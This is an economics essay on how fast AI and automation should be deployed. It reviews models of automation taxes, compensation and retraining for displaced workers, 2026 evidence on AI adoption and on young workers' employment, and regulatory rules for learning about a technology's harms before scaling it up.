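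Suppose the displaced workers earn $100 billion in total and firms spend $50 billion on the machines. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth 20 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and that 1 percent more machines lowers their pay by 0.2 percent. The ratio of their wages to machine spending is 2, so they add 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. Some years later, many of them have left. If their total wages have fallen to $25 billion and spending on machines has risen to $100 billion, the same calculation gives 1 percentage point. In the long run, the tax falls to zero because there are no displaced workers left for it to help.

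Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States starting in 1986, Chinese imports starting in 1991, and Colombia's cut in its average tariff on manufactured goods from 40 percent to about 13 percent between 1990 and 1992. They measure welfare as the permanent percentage change in consumption that would leave people equally well off.

| Case | Best tax at the start | Best tax later | Welfare of displaced workers | Welfare of everyone else |
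|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs | 7 to 16% | 2.5% by 2010 in the lowest case | Up 2 to 4 points | Down 1 to 2 points |
| Chinese imports | 6 to 15% | 1 to 2% by 2005 in the lowest case | Up 1 to 3 points | Down 0.01 to 0.05 points |
| Colombian tariffs, above their final level | 6 to 14% | 1 to 5% by 2020 | Up 1 to 2 points | Down 0.1 to 0.2 points |

For routine jobs, the tax turns the displaced workers' loss into a small gain. Workers displaced by Chinese imports still lose heavily, because the shock to their pay is larger and a tariff does less to offset it.

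The tax rates vary mainly because Lehr and Restrepo try different assumptions about how well households can borrow, save and share risk. If households can save, the best policy keeps the machines or imports out almost completely for four or five years and then phases them in fairly quickly. Keeping the machines out costs little in those early years because they are only slightly cheaper than workers, and the delay lets workers build up savings before their pay drops. For a new technology, the policy amounts to announcing it about five years before phasing it in.

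A tax on machines reduces output, but a small tax reduces it very little, because firms first drop the uses that were barely worth having. At first, the benefit to displaced workers is much larger than this loss, so some tax is worthwhile. As the tax rises, firms drop more valuable uses, and the formula gives the point at which to stop raising it.

About 28 percent of the workforce is in the routine jobs that machines take over. The tax costs the other 72 percent about as much in total as the displaced workers gain, so it is a net benefit only if a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone whose income has just fallen.

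Lehr and Restrepo's model supports slowing deployment for a while but leaving development alone. When they make the technology improve half as fast, average welfare falls by 0.42 percent for routine automation and 0.05 percent for Chinese imports, even with no tax in place. Slower improvement makes every use of the technology more expensive, including the best ones, and unlike a tax, it raises no revenue. But the model assumes that a tax on use wouldn't affect how fast the technology improves. If the tax reduced research spending, it would slow development too.

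A waiting period on all use is cruder than a tax because it blocks the best uses along with the marginal ones and raises no money. It makes most sense early on, when even the best uses save little.

### Workers who cannot borrow

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, firms choose the efficient amount of automation, and the tax reduces output somewhat in exchange for a fairer distribution. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms can also automate too fast even when judged only on efficiency. This happens when displaced workers take a long time to move to new jobs and can't borrow in the meantime.

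A displaced worker's income drops and then partly recovers after a move to another occupation. Someone in that position would like to borrow against the better years, and without a loan, money now is worth far more to them than money later. Firms decide how much to automate by discounting future profits at the market interest rate. With a constant interest rate, the mismatch is

e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c_0) < e^(−rt)

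The left side is what a displaced worker would give up today for a dollar in year t, where ρ is the worker's impatience and u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar to someone consuming c. The right side is what a firm would give up today for that same dollar at interest rate r.

Suppose automation cuts a worker's income to $30,000, and it will recover to $45,000 in ten years. Suppose also that the worker discounts the future at 2 percent a year, the same as the interest rate. A dollar received in ten years is then worth 82 cents today to the firm but about 55 cents to the worker, if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. Automation lowers the worker's pay in the years when the worker needs money most, and the firm has no reason to take that into account. A tax that delays some automation shifts income back into those years.

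Beraja and Zorzi calibrate the model to the United States since 1980, including unemployment benefits and progressive income tax. Automation takes 16 years to reach half its final extent without a tax, and 22 years at the best speed. The tax on automation investment that achieves this slower speed starts at about 5 percent, rises to roughly 7 percent over a decade, and is close to zero by year 25. The welfare of workers in automated occupations rises by 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent, partly because the tax lowers the value of firms. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 percent.

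That is a small gain for a large delay. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), a working-paper version, estimated the gain at 4 percent, twenty times as high. Slower automation is better in both versions, but the difference matters a great deal to a policymaker deciding whether the tax is worthwhile.

The gain could be larger or smaller for AI. It grew in experiments where the wage gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it did after 1980, which could well happen with AI. But the problem depends on workers being unable to borrow, and Beraja and Zorzi point out that AI for language tasks tends to affect skilled, better-paid people who can borrow more easily. A displaced lawyer, for example, can probably live on savings longer than a displaced cashier.

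### Paying displaced workers instead

A government could let firms automate at full speed and compensate the people who lose out. Lehr and Restrepo accept that this is better in principle than slowing automation. If the government could identify every displaced worker and replace their lost income, the best tax on machines would be zero, because the economy would keep all the extra output and nobody would be worse off.

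Aid for displaced workers is hard to target because a clerk who lost work to software is hard to tell apart from one who lost it because the firm was badly run. Trade Adjustment Assistance checks each case, and Lehr and Restrepo take the small sums it paid during the surge in Chinese imports as a sign that it reaches few of the people it is meant to help.

Broader support avoids the checks by going to anyone with a low income, but then many recipients are people who weren't displaced by machines, and some of them may work less. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government combine a more generous safety net with a tax on machines, the best policy raises the marginal income tax rate by only 1 percentage point and leaves the tax on machines about the same. However, the existing American safety net replaces about 17 cents of each lost dollar, and taking it into account makes the best tax on machines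 lower and shorter-lived. Countries with more generous support should therefore have less reason to slow automation for this purpose.

Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the government would have to pay workers in automated occupations an average of $19,116 each in wage supplements to help them as much as the best automation tax does. That amount, in present value, is about 29 percent of one year's average earnings, and the total is about $1.1 trillion. The government could recover some of that from other workers without leaving them worse off than under the tax, but it would still be about $923 billion short. By comparison, Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget, continued indefinitely, would be worth $27.6 billion.

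Based on these figures, compensation would need a far larger programme than the United States has, but that doesn't mean it would cost society more than slowing down. A wage supplement moves money from one person to another, so the loss to society is any economic harm from the taxes that fund it, plus the cost of running the programme. Beraja and Zorzi don't estimate either for a programme of that size. With efficient taxes and good records of who lost work to a machine, supplements could be the better choice.

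Levy Yeyati doesn't model income support as an alternative, but does look at training. The best speed of adoption is higher when more people retrain each year. Levy Yeyati recommends building training capacity before job losses peak, because that is when people are most likely to give up, and suggests subsidising firms to retrain their own staff so that they never join the queue.

This is an incomplete argument against slowing down because extra training capacity costs nothing in the model. The model therefore can't show whether another 100,000 places would cost more or less than another year's delay. The other two models don't settle this either. Lehr and Restrepo think limited training capacity is an important reason for gradual change but leave it out of their calculations, and Beraja and Zorzi exclude job programmes from their calibration because their record is mixed.

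Retraining also depends on there being other jobs to move into. In all three models, some jobs can't be automated during the transition, and displaced workers can take them. If AI later took over those jobs too, many people would have to retrain twice, and the models would overstate the benefits of training. Compensation would then look better by comparison, since money is useful even to someone whose next occupation is about to disappear.

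### Reasons to move and promises to stop

Protection can also encourage people to stay in their current jobs. A clerk who expects a tax to hold up clerical pay for ten years has less reason to retrain this year. Lehr and Restrepo account for this in versions of the model where the original tax plan would cut workers' efforts to move by 10, 20 or 50 percent. The best policy still starts with a tax, because few people could have moved in the first years anyway. But the tax then falls faster, and in some versions it becomes a subsidy for the machines by 2020. The subsidy lowers pay in the old jobs, which increases the reward for leaving them.

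In Beraja and Zorzi's model, displaced workers can be too eager to change occupations, because someone who can't borrow may have no other way to raise their income. If the government cares only about efficiency and spells of unemployment are not too long, discouraging some of these moves is a further reason for the tax. If the government also wants to help displaced workers relative to everyone else, this effect is a reason against the tax, because when fewer of them move, pay stays higher in the occupations they would have joined. Levy Yeyati's model can't address the objection, because nobody in it retrains before losing a job and effort doesn't affect the chance of success.

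All three models also assume that the government will keep to its plan, and their results depend on this. The taxes help only while displaced workers are still moving to new jobs. After that they only reduce output, but by then firms and workers may rely on the protection and the government on the revenue.

Colombia's government first planned to open up to trade gradually, but then cut tariffs quickly because it feared that a change in the political climate would stop a gradual reform halfway. It also worried that firms would not restructure if they doubted the reform would last. Lehr and Restrepo report this history, but their recommended timetable does not account for these concerns. Their path would have left tariffs at a quarter of their original level in 2000, six years after the president who started the reform left office.

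They calculate that Colombia's speed would have been justified if displaced workers had moved to other industries at a rate of 20 percent a year, but they estimate that the rate was 3 percent. The risk of political reversal could also justify a fast reform. Colombia's reform raised the welfare of unaffected workers by 2.4 percent. It displaced 3.4 percent of the workforce, and a slower version would have reduced those workers' losses by 1 to 2 points. On those figures, a chance of a few percent that opponents would entirely reverse the slower reform would cancel its advantage.

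## How fast AI is spreading and what it has done to jobs

Slowing AI down can spare workers a long wait for new jobs only if firms are adopting it fast enough to cause one. Estimates of adoption vary with the measure used. In 2026, about 39 percent of American workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for work in a given week, and about a quarter of businesses used some form of AI, but generative AI helped with only about 6 percent of working hours. The share of hours matters most here because people lose work when AI does the tasks that used to fill their day, whereas a firm can adopt AI by buying a few subscriptions without displacing anyone.

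### Users, firms and working hours

Generative AI spread faster than personal computers or the internet. In their national survey of AI use, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it at home or at work by late 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2025 the share was about 55 percent. Personal computers reached about 20 percent three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and the internet about 30 percent three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

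Bick and colleagues found that by late 2024 generative AI had spread at work only about as fast as the PC had, but it has probably pulled ahead since. The share of employed adults who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. By comparison, about 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and about 37 percent did in 1989, eight years after IBM launched its PC. The comparison favours AI, though, because an early PC cost a firm thousands of dollars and anyone can try a chatbot for free.

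Businesses report much lower use than workers do. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services when the US Census Bureau began asking in September 2023, and about 10 percent had by late 2025. The share jumped when the Bureau started asking about AI in any business function in November 2025, so the two series can't be read as one trend. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share on this broader question rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent by early October 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it was 40.7 percent, according to a calculation from the same survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

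Most American firms are tiny, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of employees who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the start of 2026 had about 32 percent of all employees. Employees also use chatbots that their employers haven't adopted, or that the person answering the survey doesn't know about.

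Some widely quoted figures are higher because of who is in the sample. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses whose spending passes through Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product in September 2026, but those businesses aren't a cross-section of the economy. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

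Workers and firms still seem to make limited use of AI. American workers used generative AI for 6.3 percent of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. They estimated that it saved them 2.2 percent of their hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use it. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but at least half use it in only 40 percent of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

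Many people outside rich countries do not yet use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

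### Fast by one measure, slow by another

The S-curve in Levy Yeyati's model offers a rough way to put these figures on one scale. If a share s follows such a curve towards 100 percent, two surveys t years apart give its steepness:

κ = [ln(s₂ / (1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))] / t

Going from 10 to 90 percent then takes about 4.4 / κ years.

| American measure | Change | κ | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
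|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function | 17.3 to 24.6 percent in 11 months | 0.50 | 9 |
| Workers using generative AI in the past week | 28.2 to 39.2 percent in 21 months | 0.28 | 16 |
| Working hours that generative AI assists | 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about 21 months | 0.26 | 17 |

The best speed in Levy Yeyati's calibration was 0.36, or about twelve years. Firms are adopting AI faster than that, but its share of working hours is growing more slowly.

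These estimates are crude. They assume that everyone ends up using AI for everything. If AI use levelled off at 35 percent of working hours instead, κ for hours would be about 0.29, still below the best speed. More importantly, Levy Yeyati's curve describes jobs that AI takes over, whereas people still work the hours that AI assists. Displacement could be slower than the last row of the table because much assistance never eliminates a job. It could also be faster because the survey relies on workers to report their hours, and no worker is left to report a job done entirely by an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself). Payroll records are the place to look for jobs lost this way.

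### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much a language model could help with their tasks, using ratings from GPT-4, and divides them into five groups.

They found no mass displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group and 6 percent in the sample overall. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year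 earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs less often than before. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell only about 2 percent, because jobs in less exposed occupations replaced most of the missing ones, much as other jobs did for young women after telephone exchanges were automated. But employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by up to 11 percent.

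The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over from those where they mostly work through tasks with the model. Young people's employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, but didn't fall significantly as collaborative use increased. Higher interest rates or a glut of remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

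Factors other than AI may explain part of the gap between the most and least exposed groups. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The market for graduates could have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. AI could also be good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020. Their relative position has since fallen by about 30 points, 13 of which only reversed that boom.

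The ADP sample may exaggerate the gap too. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small a gap to distinguish from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in finance, information and professional services, at 23 and 21 points, but differ in education, health and public administration. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't rule out that young people found similar work at smaller employers.

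### Employers that adopted AI and employers that did not

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests whether the employers using AI in Denmark are the ones hiring fewer young people, which the American payroll data can't show. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared how adopters and non-adopters had changed since ChatGPT's release.

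Adopting chatbots made almost no difference to earnings or hours. The estimates rule out average effects of more than 2 percent, and people who used chatbots daily or reported saving over an hour a day had done no better or worse than others. Young people's employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, as in the United States, but it had not fallen more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in those that didn't. Within the margin of error, workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. That is nearly a quarter of the fall, so AI could still have contributed somewhat.

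Jobs survived partly because workers used the time they saved to do other work. About 85 percent of users spent it on other tasks, and at workplaces with active chatbot programmes, about 17 percent had taken on new tasks that AI created, such as checking its output. The main change in the official records was that adopters moved into new occupations more often. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed people, although some of those who moved might have done well anyway.

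French data from two years later look similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI, while firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others.

Young people lost ground in exposed occupations in all three countries, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. Danish records show that this happened both at employers that had adopted chatbots and at those that hadn't. One explanation is that AI had little to do with these losses. Another, which Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge, is that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. In that case, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal AI's effect.

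The comparison is also weakened by AI use at the workplaces without programmes, where about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job despite getting no encouragement, tools or training. The records end in December 2024, before agents could do much. That early end date can't fully explain why the results differ from the American ones, since most of the gap in the ADP data was already there in 2024.

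Unemployment figures for new graduates look reassuring, but they would miss much of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a restaurant counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They thought that summer might be the first with enough AI at work for an effect to show.

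Employers report little change so far. Tabarrok notes that in the Census Bureau's survey of winter 2025–26, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. Such answers can miss jobs that managers never advertised. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years. That is about 0.2 percent a year, compared with a peak of 1.3 percent a year in the slow version of Levy Yeyati's transition.

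### Do institutions already slow AI down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the slower work of reorganising firms around those products. Factory owners took about forty years to get the main benefits of electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories to suit the motors. On this view, the number of users is a poor measure of the pace of change. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise comparisons between AI and the PC for ignoring how many hours people use each.

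In their account, safety concerns also slow the spread of AI. Organisations hesitate to rely on it where mistakes have serious consequences, and regulators and courts give them reason to. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that the medical software company Epic sold to American hospitals. When outside researchers tested it, it missed about two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

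The shallow use in the American surveys fits this view well, but health care fits it less neatly. According to Kent Applied, 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses, and their share had grown faster since the previous November. However, the Census question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. Health care businesses could still be just as cautious about using AI for diagnosis.

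People who expect faster change think that the obstacles slowing adoption are specific to current products. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AI that a company could take on like a remote employee. A firm has to redesign its work around a chatbot, but an agent that used the same email, documents and programs as everyone else would fit into the existing work. Aschenbrenner thought such agents might arrive before firms had finished integrating weaker models, so that the economic effect would come in a jump. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that if AI systems really were like skilled people on a server, firms would bring them in faster than they hire humans. He therefore took slow adoption as a sign that the systems still lack important abilities.

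Which side of the disagreement is right depends on what is slowing firms' adoption of AI. If firms hold back because AI makes too many mistakes or lacks information about their business, better agents will remove the obstacle. Better agents will help much less where the law requires a licensed doctor's signature, an insurer won't cover an unsupervised system, or customers want to speak to a person. Even these barriers protect jobs only as long as one person can't sign off the work of ten agents. New companies could also avoid a slow reorganisation by building their operations around AI from the start.

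If agents were replacing whole jobs on a large scale, employment in the most exposed occupations should have fallen for workers of all ages, but payroll data show that by June 2026 it hadn't. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly for the years since 2022, but it is weak evidence about agents, which have had much less time to spread. The fall in young people's hiring also points to a limit in their argument. If employers do stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do, slow diffusion won't protect the people they would have hired.

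### Where a deliberate limit would bite

A short delay would hardly change anything for most of the economy. If a government froze all new use of AI at work for six months, less than 1 percent of American working hours would be affected, because at the recent pace AI's share of those hours would otherwise have risen from 6.3 percent to about 7.1 percent. Delaying the release of a new model by six months would affect even fewer hours, because people could keep expanding their use of existing models. Three quarters of American businesses report using no AI, and a delay to the newest model would matter little to most of them. It would also matter little in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where adoption is already slower than any limit governments are likely to set would allow.

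A limit on deployment would matter most for firms that have already reorganised around AI. Bonney and colleagues found that between 50 and 60 percent of very large American firms in information, finance and professional services use AI. Once a firm has connected its software to a developer's models, it can often switch to a newer one within days. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly slow the first adoption of AI and do less to slow upgrades. If a new model could do a whole job that the old one only helped with, these firms could act on that almost at once. A waiting period for new models, or for giving agents certain kinds of work, would slow them down.

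Young people looking for their first job in an exposed occupation might gain less from slower deployment than these firms' current staff. If employers have cut hiring because AI already does the work, slower deployment could keep some entry-level jobs open for longer. But if they have cut hiring because they expect AI to take over the work, a delay that everyone expects to end in a year might not persuade them to train a junior programmer who needs two years to become useful.

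The effect of a speed limit would also depend heavily on how legislators measured adoption. If they set the limit at Levy Yeyati's best speed and measured adoption by working hours, it would restrain businesses only if agents made use grow faster than its 2026 pace. If they counted the firms using AI, the United States would already be over the limit, largely because of businesses that use it for a few marketing tasks.

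## When it pays to learn about harms before scaling up

Often nobody knows yet how harmful a new technology is. A slow start gives people time to find out, but they give up benefits while they wait, and they may learn nothing. The models of adjustment costs leave out this reason for going slowly because they assume everyone knows what the technology will do. In those models, a slower pace only gives workers more time to move.

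Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being good and a 10 percent chance of being bad. At full scale, a good one is worth 10 a year and a bad one costs 60 a year, in billions of dollars, say. At smaller scales, the gains and losses shrink in proportion. A year of full use is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average. A government looking two years ahead could expect any of these totals:

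| Choice | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once, permanent | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 percent pilot, permanent, reveals the truth | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Full scale at once, reversible, reveals the truth | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Learning whether the technology is bad raises the expected value of year two from 3 to 9, because the government no longer risks running a bad technology at full scale. Waiting gives up the 3 that year one would have brought. Waiting is better than permanent full-scale use if it has more than a 50 percent chance of revealing that a bad technology is bad.

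The pilot does slightly worse than waiting because, if the technology is bad, a tenth of it stays in use. But the pilot would do better than waiting if waiting had less than a 95 percent chance of exposing the harm. Reversible full-scale use has the highest average because the government gains something while it learns. But it also carries a 10 percent chance of losing 60 in one year, so a cautious government might still wait.

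Permanence matters more over a longer horizon because a permanent mistake lasts for all of it. Over ten years, permanent full-scale use is worth 30, waiting a year and learning the truth is worth 81, and reversible use is worth 84. Waiting is still worth only 3 less than reversible use.

Learning by waiting means learning about a technology over time while its use stays at the same level, and learning by doing means learning about it by using it more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies adopting AI. In the model, a company that runs a pilot learns how AI works in its own organisation, while one that waits learns only how far the technology has advanced. Similarly, governments can watch other countries' experience with AI, but they won't fully learn from it how their own schools or courts will cope.

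### When time alone brings the news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which people learn about the risks of a new technology by waiting. Each sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, whose productivity grows faster. A disaster may occur, meaning the new technology turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors. If one does, every sector using the technology suffers damage each year, and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, and their confidence grows at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

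A planner who counts all the damage should let a sector switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year, where Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage (δ) exceeds the output of the new one. ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates for the old and new technologies.

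In the calibration, both technologies start out equally productive, the old one grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using it would then be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. These numbers are rough. For example, the 20 percent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman wanted to include lesser misuses.

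The rule then gives these shares of sectors using the new technology:

| Growth of the new technology | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | All sectors by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 percent a year | 3% | 29% | 78% | about year 43 |
| 3.8 percent a year | 5% | 14% | 30% | about year 59 |

Adoption speeds up over time in both cases, so its curve is convex. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so each halving of μ makes the technology acceptable in sectors where it could do roughly twice as much damage. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe the best path as "gradual and typically convex". But if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology and not in how much damage it does, learning can favour a quick start followed by a slow finish.

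The faster-growing technology starts earlier, around year 9 instead of year 18, because its extra output builds up sooner. But it takes longer to reach every sector, because damage in this model grows with the technology's productivity. A sector stuck with a net loss of 1 a year, growing at 2.6 percent, has a discounted loss of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8 percent growth, the loss is 500. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology are far in the future and a late start doesn't forfeit them.

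This result holds only if damages are large and proportional to productivity. The figure of 500 also depends heavily on the growth rate being almost equal to the discount rate. When Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume a fixed amount of damage, adoption should be faster if growth is faster, and the same is true in sectors where damage is smaller than the technology's output. They think proportional damage describes AI better. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can break into more systems, but less obvious for students who let a chatbot do their homework. A better chatbot might not make that problem much worse.

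Companies adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if each sector had its own rate, equal to μλη(δ − γ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N), where γ is the damage that companies in the sector bear themselves. A single rate for all sectors usually can't correct it, because it delays adoption in every sector without changing the order. It can work only if the companies that would do the most damage also bear the most. Suppose AI could do 5 units of damage through a social media platform, which would bear 1 of them, and 2 units through a warehouse, which would bear both. Under any common tax, the platform adopts AI before the warehouse does, although the reverse would be better for society.

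Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox for the other cases. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, and the rest have to wait until a set date. In their model, at least one version of the sandbox is always better than no regulation if companies bear less than the full damage. The regulator still has to know which sectors are dangerous, but it doesn't have to set a separate tax rate for each.

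### When harms show only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society would learn just as much about a technology's harms if nobody used it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also examines the case where people discover harm only through use. In that case, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the scale of use, so using it at 40 percent of full scale gives a 40 percent chance of discovery.

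With the numbers of the opening example and a first-year scale of x, the expected two-year totals are

reversible use: 3 + 9x

permanent use: 3 + 9x − 6x²

Of the 9x, 3x is the average value of using the technology in year one, and 6x is the value of possibly catching the harm before year two. The 6x² term is the expected loss from discovering the harm but being unable to scale back. If use is reversible, full scale is best and gives a total of 12. If use is permanent, the best scale is 75 percent, which gives a total of about 6.4. A permanent 10 percent pilot is worth only 3.8, compared with 8.7 in the opening example, because it now has a 90 percent chance of missing the harm.

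Learning by doing can even justify using a technology that looks bad on average. If the chance of harm were 20 percent, a year of full use would lose 4 on average, and with no way to learn, nobody should start. But if use is reversible, the government can expect to lose 4 in the first year and gain 8 in the second, when it continues only with a good technology. Full use is worthwhile up to a 25 percent chance of harm. (The cutoff printed in Gans's paper would be 33 percent, but it doesn't follow from the model's own payoffs.)

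If use is permanent, the prospect of learning leads optimists to start smaller and pessimists to start larger. At a 10 percent chance of harm, the government starts at 75 percent of full scale instead of 100 percent. At a 15 percent chance, it starts at 47 percent of full scale, whereas without learning it wouldn't start at all.

Gans also considers measures that make harm less severe, such as better cybersecurity or social insurance. If a bad technology caused losses of 30 a year instead of 60, discovering the harm in time would prevent half as much loss, so there would be less reason to speed up in order to learn.

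It is reasonable to assume that detection rises in proportion to scale for rare harms, but not for common ones. If full use of a bad technology would cause 50 noticeable incidents a year, a 10 percent pilot would cause about five, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 percent. The pilot's value then returns to almost 8.7. If full use would cause only one incident every ten years, even a full rollout would probably reveal nothing in the first year.

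### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. People learn more as the technology's level rises and as time passes, and some side effects appear only after the level has been high for long enough. They assume the level can never come down. A company chooses the level, knows at least as much as the regulator, and is more willing to take risks than society is. For example, it might keep all the gains from a good technology but bear only half the losses from a bad one.

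The regulator can charge the company any amount, based on the levels it has chosen so far. One such policy is an adaptive speed limit, which sets the charge φₜ at date t to

φₜ = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ ℓ̄ₜ, and φₜ = +∞ if ℓₜ > ℓ̄ₜ

where ℓₜ is the company's level and ℓ̄ₜ is a cap. The infinite charge is a prohibition. To set the cap, the regulator works out what level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The cap can rise or stay put as evidence comes in, but it never falls. In the opening example with learning by waiting, the cap is zero in year one. In year two it rises to full scale if the news is good and stays at zero if the news is bad.

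Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this speed limit, φ̄, solves

max over φ { min over F, U { E[Σ β^(t−1) V(μₜ, ℓₜ)] } }

Here V is society's payoff at date t, given the probability μₜ that the technology is good and the level ℓₜ that the company chooses under policy φ. The discount factor is β, F is what the company might learn, and U is what it might want. Each policy has a worst case, which is the company that would leave society worst off under that policy. The speed limit is the policy with the best worst-case result for society.

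The proof starts with a company that knows only what the regulator knows. With such a company, no policy can do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee a better result across all companies. The speed limit guarantees a result at least this good with every company. A company at the cap is doing what the regulator would have done. If a company stays below the cap even though it gains more from success and suffers less from failure than society does, it must have good reason to fear harm, and its restraint helps society on average.

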